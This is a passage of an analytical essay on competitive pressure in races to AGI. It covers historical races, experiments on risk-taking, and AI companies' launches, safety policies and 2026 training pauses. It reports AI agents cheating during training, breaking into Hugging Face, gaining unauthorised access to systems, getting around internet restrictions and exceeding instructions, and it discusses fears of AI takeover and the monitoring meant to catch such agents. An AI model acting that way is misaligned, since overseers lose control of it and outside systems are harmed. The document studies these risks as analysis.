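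Haste led to deaths on both sides. In January 1967, a fire during a ground test killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1, whose cabin contained pure oxygen and many flammable materials. Three months later, the Soviet Union launched Vladimir Komarov in Soyuz 1, a new spacecraft whose three uncrewed test flights had all failed in serious ways. One of Soyuz 1's solar panels didn't open, so controllers called off the launch of a second crew that was supposed to meet him in orbit. His parachute failed during the return, and he died when the capsule hit the ground.

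Rivalry is a plausible cause of the decision to fly. The United States had flown ten crewed Gemini missions since the last Soviet crew went into space in March 1965. But the Apollo fire had grounded American astronauts, so the Soviet Union would probably not have lost much ground by waiting a few months. Soviet leaders also wanted a success in the fiftieth anniversary year of the revolution, which could have created a deadline even without a rival. The engineers believed they had fixed the known faults, and the parachutes had worked on the previous test flight.

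The Apollo 8 decision left better records. NASA had planned to test its lunar lander in orbit around the Earth at the end of 1968, but the lander was late. In August, the manager George Low proposed sending a crew around the Moon without it. The Saturn V rocket had never carried people, and on its second and latest flight it had shaken violently, lost two engines early and failed to restart its third stage. Without a lander, the crew would have no spare engine if the main one failed in lunar orbit. (Two years later, the lander's engine and supplies kept the crew of Apollo 13 alive.)

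American intelligence had given NASA a reason to hurry. In an April 1968 estimate, since declassified, it judged that the Soviet Union would probably try to send people around the Moon, possibly late that year but more likely in 1969. In September, the uncrewed Soviet craft Zond 5 flew around the Moon and returned with live tortoises on board. NASA publicly confirmed the lunar mission in November, and Apollo 8 reached the Moon on Christmas Eve.

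But Low proposed the mission a month before Zond 5 flew, and he had a reason besides Soviet competition. The lander wasn't ready, and if NASA had waited for it, the agency might have missed Kennedy's deadline of landing by the end of the decade. The rival probably made a bold plan more attractive, but it didn't create the plan. The two causes are hard to separate, though, because Kennedy's deadline was itself a product of the rivalry. NASA also did a good deal of safety work first, testing fixes for the rocket's faults and making the mission depend on a successful crewed flight in Earth orbit, Apollo 7, in October.

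Apollo 8 ended the contest to send people around the Moon first. The Soviet Union kept testing its Zond craft but never flew it with a crew. This looks like the discouragement effect, although safety mattered too, because the Zond that flew in November 1968 had lost cabin pressure and crashed on landing. The Soviet Union continued work on a landing after Apollo 11 succeeded in July 1969, but its giant rocket failed on all four test flights and it abandoned the programme in the mid-1970s. For years, Soviet officials denied having tried to land anyone on the Moon, and admitted it only in 1989. NASA cut back sooner, cancelling its last three planned landings in 1970, mainly to save money, since the race was already won.

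### Limits of the comparison

Three famous cases can't show how often projects overestimate their rivals. People remember the German bomb and the missile gap partly because the fear so far exceeded the threat. American intelligence, by contrast, underestimated the Soviet bomb project. According to the historian Vince Houghton, experts in the late 1940s thought 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. A project that relaxed whenever its rival seemed slow would have been badly surprised by that test.

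The cases are also connected, so they provide less evidence than three independent races would. The same two superpowers took part in the missile gap and the Moon race, often with the same rockets, and American leaders brought lessons from one contest to the next. The cases don't include governments that feared a rival and chose not to race, except for Germany, which briefly considered building the bomb.

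The Manhattan Project's leaders also had different motives from those of an AI company. They were fighting a world war against a government that was murdering millions of people, so their enmity was extreme. They could draw on a state's budget. Ord warns that new technologies such as AI may involve companies rather than wartime governments, and points out that the bomb was a weapon from the start. An AI company may fear a rival less than the Allies feared Hitler, but it also has to keep its investors.

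The dangers also differed. The risks of the Moon race fell mainly on crews who had volunteered for them, and a missile in its silo would normally do nothing unless someone launched or mishandled it. Of these dangers, only atmospheric ignition could have killed everyone during a test. The physicists could investigate that risk with a calculation based on fairly well-understood physics, but AI developers have no comparable way to calculate whether a new system will behave safely.

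## How do people behave when they fall behind in experiments and games?

Researchers can run a small race many times and change one thing about it. They can't do this with the Manhattan Project, for example by removing the German rival to see whether the Americans would have tested more carefully. They can also study real contests, such as weightlifting, that leave thousands of records of what people did when ahead or behind.

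### A race between two pretend companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them. Each player ran a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. They could see each other's earlier moves and positions.

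The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and every later one, it had a 20% chance of ending, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Players also earned points in every round, 1 each if both played Safe and 2 each if both played Unsafe. If only one played Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. Within a single round, Unsafe therefore earned more points whatever the other player did.

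At the end of the race, the winner (or each tied player) could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything. The loser faced no such risk. Similarly, in the Armstrong model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

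Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. The figures below come from the main analysis, which covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

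| Maximum risk | Share of Unsafe choices | Expected points each if both always play Unsafe | Expected points each if both always play Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 61 | 59 |
| 60% | 56% | 27 | 59 |
| 90% | 56% | 7 | 59 |

Players chose Unsafe more than half the time even in the bottom row, where two players who never did anything else could expect to earn 7 points each instead of 59. They chose it somewhat more often when the maximum was 10%, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Fernández Domingos and Han added that group later, after the first results had departed from their model. (One caption in the paper gives this difference the wrong way round.)

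### What falling behind changed

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In one regression, the odds more than doubled, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70%.

This fits the worry that carelessness spreads from one project to another, but some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout the race. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a type of regression that accounts for such differences. In that regression, when a player had just played Safe, the link between the opponent's last move and the player's next one is less than half as strong and could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

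The evidence that being ahead or behind affects play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. This effect was narrowly significant at the 5% level in a regression that controlled for each player's first move (p = 0.048), but not in one without that control (p = 0.113).

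The effect of position also depended on what the player had just done. Summing the coefficients from the regression that includes first moves gives four different figures.

| Moves in the previous round | Change in the odds of playing Unsafe for each step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both played Safe | −26% |
| Player Safe, opponent Unsafe | −7% |
| Player Unsafe, opponent Safe | +19% |
| Both played Unsafe | +23% |

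After playing Unsafe, players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely than those behind to play it again. The paper gives no separate significance tests for the lower three figures, but the effect of a player's own last move is statistically clearer (p = 0.011) than the top-row figure. A regression averaging over all four situations finds no significant effect of position. Players chose Unsafe 58% of the time, so most decisions did not follow a round in which both had played Safe.

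The title is therefore accurate only in a limited sense. After both players chose Safe in a round, those who were behind were more likely than those who were ahead to switch to Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han found this association after the fact, and they caution against treating it as causal.

The effect of falling behind may be larger than it appears. Players get ahead by choosing Unsafe more often than their opponents, so many leaders were reckless to begin with. Accounting for first moves removes some of this bias and makes the effect look slightly larger.

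But players who were behind also had a reason other than fear to choose Unsafe. Only winners could suffer setbacks, so someone who had given up on winning could collect the extra points in each round at no risk. When the maximum risk was 90% and the opponent always played Unsafe, a player who deliberately stayed half a step behind could expect about 17 points, compared with 7 for drawing level.

In this experiment, a setback took the winner's earnings and left the loser no worse off, whereas a disaster in the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Tan harms both sides. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would take a gamble that could ruin everyone. It also can't show that competition caused the Unsafe play, because it had no comparison group of players without a rival.

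### Athletes who are behind

Weightlifters reveal how much risk they are taking, because they have to announce each weight before they try to lift it. They get three attempts at each of two kinds of lift, and their best result in each counts towards the final score. A heavier weight scores more if the lift succeeds, but the lift is more likely to fail and score nothing.

*Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) studies 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. An athlete's rank often changes several times during a competition, so Genakos and Pagliero could compare the same person's choices at different ranks on the same day.

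Athletes took the most risk in sixth place. They attempted at least 1.8 kg more than when they were first, which is about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. A simpler method, which accounts less fully for how earlier lifts affect rank, gives a difference of about 0.9 kg. Below sixth place the extra risk shrank, and athletes ranked lower than 17th took no more risk than leaders.

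The distance between competitors mattered as well as their rank. Athletes attempted 1.2 kg more than usual when the competitor just ahead was close and the one just behind was far away, and 1.2 kg less in the opposite case. The discouragement effect predicts this pattern, which also resembles Stafford and colleagues' prediction that a hostile laggard cuts corners when it is fairly close but holds back when it is far behind.

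However, trailing athletes took only slightly more risk. Each additional kilogram reduced the chance of a successful lift by about 1.2 percentage points, so the extra 1.8 kg reduced a trailing athlete's chance by only about 2 points.

At any given weight, athletes were at least 10 percentage points less likely to succeed when they ranked first than when they ranked sixth. Genakos and Pagliero suspect that pressure was the cause, since athletes also failed more often at the Olympics and World Championships than at the less prestigious European Championships. If AI developers react the same way, a leader with a rival close behind could make more mistakes without deciding to cut its safety work.

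In a 2017 World Economic Forum article, Genakos compared athletes who are behind to a drug company that falls behind in a patent race and starts exploring riskier projects. The comparison is plausible, but his data include no companies, and groups may not behave as individuals do. *Leading Effect, Risk Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* examines professional teams in a two-stage contest. In theory, the team behind would take more risks in the final stage because it had nothing to lose, but the results didn't support this.

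### Scientists who fear that a rival will publish first

Scientists usually get most of the credit for a discovery if they publish it first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) asked whether competing to publish first makes them less careful. They studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, which scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data. These scores let Hill and Stein measure the quality of the work separately from the importance of the topic.

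The researchers first estimated how important each of about 20,000 protein structures would have looked beforehand, by predicting its citations from facts such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of this ranking with structures at the 10th. About 10% of the higher-ranked structures were part of a race between teams, compared with about 6% of the lower-ranked ones. Scientists finished the higher-ranked structures more than two months sooner, and their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. A drop of that size would move an average structure into the bottom quarter.

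Important proteins might be harder to work on. To check this, Hill and Stein used structures from publicly funded groups whose job is to map as many proteins as possible. These groups publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals and care much less about being first. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the quality of their work should fall as steeply as other researchers' does as proteins become more important.

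It fell much less steeply. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to competition, which they estimate lowers the quality of the important structures by 0.4 standard deviations and shortens the work by more than four months. The estimate assumes that importance and difficulty are related in the same way for both kinds of group.

A survey experiment supports the same explanation. Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a project seemed to researchers from several sciences. Those who believed it was very competitive chose to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

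Scientists in these races usually don't know whether they are ahead or behind, and they hurry because a rival might be about to publish. The study therefore doesn't show how people react to falling behind. But the scientists' situation resembles a race between secret projects, and the findings suggest that the possibility of a faster rival can be enough to make people less careful.

The penalty for coming second in science is fairly mild. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish their own. If scientists rush to avoid a loss this mild, a company that expects to lose its whole market has a much stronger reason to rush.

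But scientists' mistakes are easier to repair than those of an AGI project. Later work on the same proteins recovered most of the lost quality, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. A scientist who skips a check can expect someone to redo the experiment eventually, whereas a project that builds a dangerous AGI may not get another attempt.

### Playing out the race to AGI

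Players of the role-playing game *Intelligence Rising* can use military force to stop a rival, an option that athletes and biologists don't normally have. Teams represent the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies. They divide their research between making AI more capable and making it safer, and can also spy or negotiate. All teams choose their actions at the same time and may keep some of them secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

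*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators observed in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. In "quite a few games", the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. The attackers were usually a government and a company from the same country. Some used cyberattacks to halt the leader's research or steal its AI, others sent troops, and in a few games somebody used nuclear weapons.

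Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the side in second place felt justified because it expected the winner to threaten its survival. In the Armstrong model's terms, enmity was close to 1. The researchers came to see a promise to leave the losing side's government and values alone as critical to a good outcome. Without one, even a leader that had done its safety work well could provoke a war by getting close to the finish.

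Players representing companies often urged governments to take AI safety seriously. But when they were trying to finish first, they either ignored safety until the end or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitators explicitly gave teams the choice to delay their most advanced AI. No team delayed because of an imminent safety concern, even though many players knew the risks well. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

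Some players agreed to pause at an earlier stage, and their games often ended better. But such agreements were rare, and players often broke them in secret. Teams also tended to finish on the same turn, so the teams that had fallen behind were not the only ones reluctant to delay.

These observations are much less precise than the results of an experiment. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' actions and wrote the paper from their own recollections, with standard written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They describe how often patterns occurred only in loose terms such as "quite a few". The game may also encourage attacks near the end, because a team in second place doesn't have to live with the consequences after the game is over.

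### From players to companies and states

Each kind of evidence leaves out something that would matter in a race to AGI.

| Evidence | Who chose | Could they see who was ahead? | Who paid for a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race experiment | Individuals playing companies | Yes | The winner |
| Weightlifting | Professional athletes and their coaches | Yes | The athlete |
| Protein research | Teams of scientists | Usually not | Mainly those who later redid the work |
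| *Intelligence Rising* | Small groups playing leaders | In part | Everyone, but only in the game |

In the race experiment, each person had two minutes to decide, and the prize was £2. An AI company takes months over a major release, and its managers, safety staff and investors may want different things. Long discussion could weaken the impulse to copy a rival's last move, or it could turn that impulse into company policy. The experiment therefore shows how some people react to a rival but is poor evidence of how strongly a company would react.

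The weightlifting results are a better guide to decisions by professionals, because the athletes had trained for years and cared deeply about winning. Coaches also choose many of the weights, so the extra risk doesn't come only from an athlete's excitement on the platform. But a failed lift uses up one attempt and normally endangers nobody else, so the study can't show how much risk people would impose on others.

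Protein research is the closest match to an AI company. Teams work on a structure for a year or more, their careers depend partly on the outcome, and Hill and Stein measured the care they took. The match is imperfect because a poor structure isn't a catastrophe. The physicists of the Manhattan Project hurried in many ways but still calculated whether their bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. An AI company might likewise rush its ordinary checks but take more care over a danger that could kill its own staff.

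Only the simulation games include the spying, threats and war available to states, but their players were imitating political leaders. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that participants, most of them from Europe and the United States, were less comfortable playing China, and that even Americans struggled to switch between a Democratic president and a Republican one. The games are therefore more useful for identifying what a government might do than for estimating how likely it is to do it. One such possibility is an attack on the front-runner, and Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba shows that a real government may also respond to a rival's lead with a move that risks war.

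## How have AI companies responded to faster rivals?

Evidence of how AI companies respond to rivals comes from their safety policies, launch announcements and occasional explanations of delays, and from journalists' reports of what employees say happened inside the companies. A company that hurries after a rival's launch might have been about to hurry anyway, so timing alone is weak evidence that the rival caused the rush. Stronger evidence comes from companies that have named competition as a reason, and from insiders who describe what their managers wanted.

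### Earlier launches and shorter tests

Anthropic trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. In March 2023, Anthropic explained that it had begun deploying Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. By its own account, its rivals' progress affected when it deployed Claude but did not make it less careful. Anthropic had been worried about speeding up the field, and a model that was no longer far ahead would speed it up less.

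Google responded to ChatGPT more hastily. It announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented one that used OpenAI's technology. Bloomberg reported in April that Google's head of AI governance had overruled a risk assessment by her staff, who thought Bard wasn't ready. She replied that a group of senior managers had approved a limited, experimental launch.

The best-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives wanted to launch ahead of Google, and that safety staff had nine days for testing. Employees told The Washington Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners. Insiders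 thus linked shorter safety testing to the timing of Google's conference, which fits the usual argument that competition leads companies to test less. But OpenAI was competing for a week's publicity, and nobody has suggested that Google was about to reach AGI.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best at a much lower price. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a new competitor was invigorating and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". It's unclear which ones he meant. OpenAI released its o3-mini model later that week, but before R1 came out, it had already promised that model for the end of January.

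In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its most powerful models, compared with months previously. People familiar with the tests blamed competition. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient, which could also be true, since automated tests can run much faster than manual ones. Testing time didn't fall steadily, since outside testers later had three weeks with GPT-5.

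Companies responding to a rival's lead can also take time away from work other than safety. After Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health agents. It released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, said the code red had helped but wasn't the reason the model came out that week.

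### Exceptions for rivals in safety policies

From 2023, the leading companies wrote policies that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Several of those policies let the company use weaker safeguards if a rival did.

| Policy | What another developer has to do first | What the company promised in return |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Scale up so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent | To consult governments before loosening its restrictions |
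| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pass a danger threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | To acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Develop or release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | To announce the change and remain more protective than the rival |

Between 2023 and 2024, Anthropic broadened its exception from an emergency measure against something like a rogue state to one that an ordinary competitor could trigger. Google DeepMind's exception was vaguer. The company wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own safety measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

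OpenAI's clause, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, has the most conditions. Before lowering its own requirements, the company must rigorously confirm that the rival's system exists and lacks the safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

These clauses are based on marginal risk, the extra danger that one more system adds. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model may prevent little harm. This reasoning is much weaker for an AI that escapes its developer's control, because each system that might escape adds a separate danger. If two systems each have an independent 10% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 19%.

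OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival stops it from lowering its safeguards to the rival's level, but it lets the least careful developer determine how far everyone else may lower theirs. Permission to weaken safeguards doesn't show that a company will do so, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards when it built its first model with critical cyber capabilities in 2026.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it replaced a strict rule for stopping training with more flexible responses. Under the old rule, which Semafor called a binary trigger, Anthropic had to stop training once a model crossed a set threshold, unless it was sure the model was safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to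 put safety measures in place while others carried on.

No other event in this record has a clearer link to rivals than Anthropic's change in February, because the company itself named them as a reason. Anthropic also said that government action on AI safety had been slower than it expected. The change was to a promise about the future, and nobody showed that Anthropic had shortened a test.

According to TIME, the new policy still commits Anthropic to delaying development if its leaders believe both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. If they believed it had fallen behind, Anthropic would be free to continue. This is consistent with the Armstrong model, in which only a project with a lead can be careful without losing.

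### The pauses of 2026

Both companies then held back work several times within a year.

| Date (2026) | Company | What it held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview | The model was learning to cheat |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its training environments, for about a month | Flawed environments were arriving faster than staff could check them |
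| July–August | OpenAI | Training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Its models had broken into Hugging Face |
| August | OpenAI | Parts of Astra's development and release | Astra might have critical cyber capabilities |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests |
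| 25 September | OpenAI | Training of its latest models | Its agents had exceeded their instructions |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next models, until at least January | Security and alignment needed to improve first |

Most of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks by trial and error and is rewarded for success. A training environment is a set of such tasks with a way of scoring them. If the scoring has a flaw, the model may learn to cheat. Pretraining, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data, comes earlier, so a delay there delays every later stage.

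The pauses were partial. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the company's largest run was on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August with new security requirements in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted of OpenAI and Anthropic, "But neither is stopping."

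They still took a lot of resources. OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring system alone used computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models were using. That is a direct measure of the trade-off in the earlier sections' models, at least for this kind of safety work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, during its clean-up in the spring, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, while its product teams stopped developing most new features.

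The reasons for OpenAI's September pause are less clear. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) attributed it to an agent that got around internet restrictions during a training run and reached a public chatbot. Neither account involves a competitor.

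Unlike the other companies' responses, Anthropic's delay to pretraining did not follow an incident. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had acted proactively. He called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, a passage also quoted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). If a company is three months ahead and its rivals keep going, a six-week delay halves its lead.

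Outsiders can't easily check how much delay the pause caused. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought such a public statement would be hard to fake because an employee would probably expose it.

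### How rivals encouraged caution

No company's reason for slowing down was that a rival was too fast to catch, so the pauses are not examples of the discouragement effect. Rivals did influence the companies in other ways.

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests, which is how it found its July incidents. If OpenAI had kept its failure secret, Anthropic might have continued to rely on a single layer of protection.

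Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the two companies also seemed to be competing over which took safety more seriously, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left for a more capable model. Several senior people who had worked on safety and ethics left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused. A company in a race needs its researchers, so when they threaten to resign, caution can delay it less than losing them would.

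Events in August suggest that companies don't simply copy each other. On 14 August, Anthropic said that its safeguards, if followed, made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. OpenAI still announced its pause four days later. But the companies differed less than their statements suggested. Anthropic revealed on 31 August that it had paused some of its own training for several weeks, so part of that training was probably on hold when it said it had no need to stop.

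But OpenAI had reasons to pause that had little to do with restraint in a race. Its models had attacked another company, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and lawmakers were watching. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the changes were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just case-by-case decisions.

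### Did the companies that slowed down lose ground?

OpenAI doesn't appear to have lost much from the August pause. It released Astra in early September, about a month after first announcing the slowdown. Demand was then so high that, to save computing power, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Its main American competitor had also put some training on hold for part of August, which limited OpenAI's losses. Nobody knows how many customers OpenAI would have won with an earlier launch.

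In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman accepted that the shift towards safety would have downsides but thought it was worthwhile. At a staff meeting a few days earlier, he had raised the possibility of a joint pause with rival companies.

It was too early at the start of December to judge Anthropic's delay, but Google DeepMind was not waiting. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that Google DeepMind had credited Gemini's recent leap to self-improvement, a day before Amodei proposed limiting self-improvement. A company that limits its use of AI in research therefore has at least one strong competitor that benefits from such use.

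These were also short pauses by companies at or near the front. They are weak evidence about what either company would do if safety work needed a year and a rival were two months behind, as in the *AI 2027* scenario.

### The employees' statement

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement addressed to the US government. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then improve faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They said society might need the option to buy time, but that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

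They asked only that the government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Someone who opposed slowing down now could sign the request to have the option of slowing down later.

The signatories included Amodei and Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and senior staff at Google. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, described a "deadly race" in which nobody was willing to stop alone. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

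The statement is unusually good evidence about incentives because the people who feel the pressure described it themselves, and they came from competing companies. It is poorer evidence about how strong the pressure is. Executives who want to keep going have a reason to say that competition leaves them no choice, and OpenAI managed to pause part of its training on its own that same summer.

The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, listed the objections that quickly followed. Critics accused the signatories of virtue signalling and naivety about China. Others suspected regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to protect themselves. They pointed out that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could in theory stop themselves.

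Anthropic had answered the last of these objections in June, arguing that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever continued, as The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reported. It said a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories, rules for when it started and ended, and someone to oversee it. That week, OpenAI said instead that democratic governments and not "private companies acting alone" must decide the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By September, Altman was openly considering coordination between companies.

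### Amodei's case for slower progress

Amodei (2026) set out his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of progress. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a large group of agents pursued a score so single-mindedly that they attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

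He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when a well-known open letter called for one. Models then couldn't act coherently on their own, so he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are capable enough to misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. If slowing down gained a year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, researchers could use the time to make it much safer.

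By pacing, Amodei means giving companies enough time to align and protect their models, and giving outsiders enough time to confirm that they have done so. He does not mean that training should halt. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent it.
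3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

The embedded evaluators in the first step matter most for a race. They would check that a company was keeping its promises, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. If two companies were each willing to slow down as long as the other did, evaluators could give each some assurance that the other had slowed down. They might be able to do this without telling a rival how capable the company's best model was, which is the information that causes alarm in the Armstrong model.

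Anthropic committed to this step immediately, without waiting for others, and began working with evaluators that autumn. The other two steps depend on rivals or governments.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf doubts that the evaluators would be independent. He points out that banks have the supervisors whom Amodei cites as a precedent because governments require them. He argues that an evaluator who works at a desk in Anthropic for a fraction of an Anthropic salary will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before its collapse.

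Amodei asked governments to make the other companies accept evaluators, and in November he included evaluators in his proposals for a federal law. A legal requirement would answer part of Karpf's objection, but it would still matter who pays the evaluators.

### Leading a race while trying to slow it

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), came out on 30 November with the news of the training delay. It discusses Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a race to the top. The idea is that a successful company that behaves responsibly can lead others to copy it, because they want the same recruits and customers. When new employees chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, Amodei tells them to let the companies they turned down know why. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

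He writes that this works best for the company in front, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". A leader that pushes ahead to set a good example also gives its rivals a reason to hurry.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, accepts the admission but draws a harsher conclusion. He thinks Anthropic's strategy is a bad bargain because it makes other companies race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can set an example from second place, though less powerfully. How much that weakens the argument for leading depends on how much influence a company loses with its lead, which nobody has measured.

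Anthropic also made several smaller changes that autumn. It held back the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its systems for detecting misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability research to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capability researchers. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research aimed at improving future ones.

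The waiting period gives staff time to notice problems before a model starts helping to build its successor. It disrupts Anthropic's work less than a two-week halt would, because its researchers can continue with the previous model. Amodei called it an experiment and said the period might grow longer. He wants Congress to set a similar speed limit for everyone, to prevent AI from improving itself without human guidance.

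OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. They also argued that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. Both companies now wanted common limits, but neither was willing to leave the race.

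### Who gains when everyone slows down?

Karpf charges that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which he described in September as winning the AI race. Anthropic already did much of the testing it wanted governments to require, so rivals would have to spend money to catch up. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares in the company. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

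Whether a slowdown favours the leader depends on the kind of slowdown. In the example from the first section, Project A is 70% of the way to AGI and advances 2 percentage points a month, while Project B is at 50% and advances 5.

| Rule | A finishes | B finishes |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Month 15 | Month 10 |
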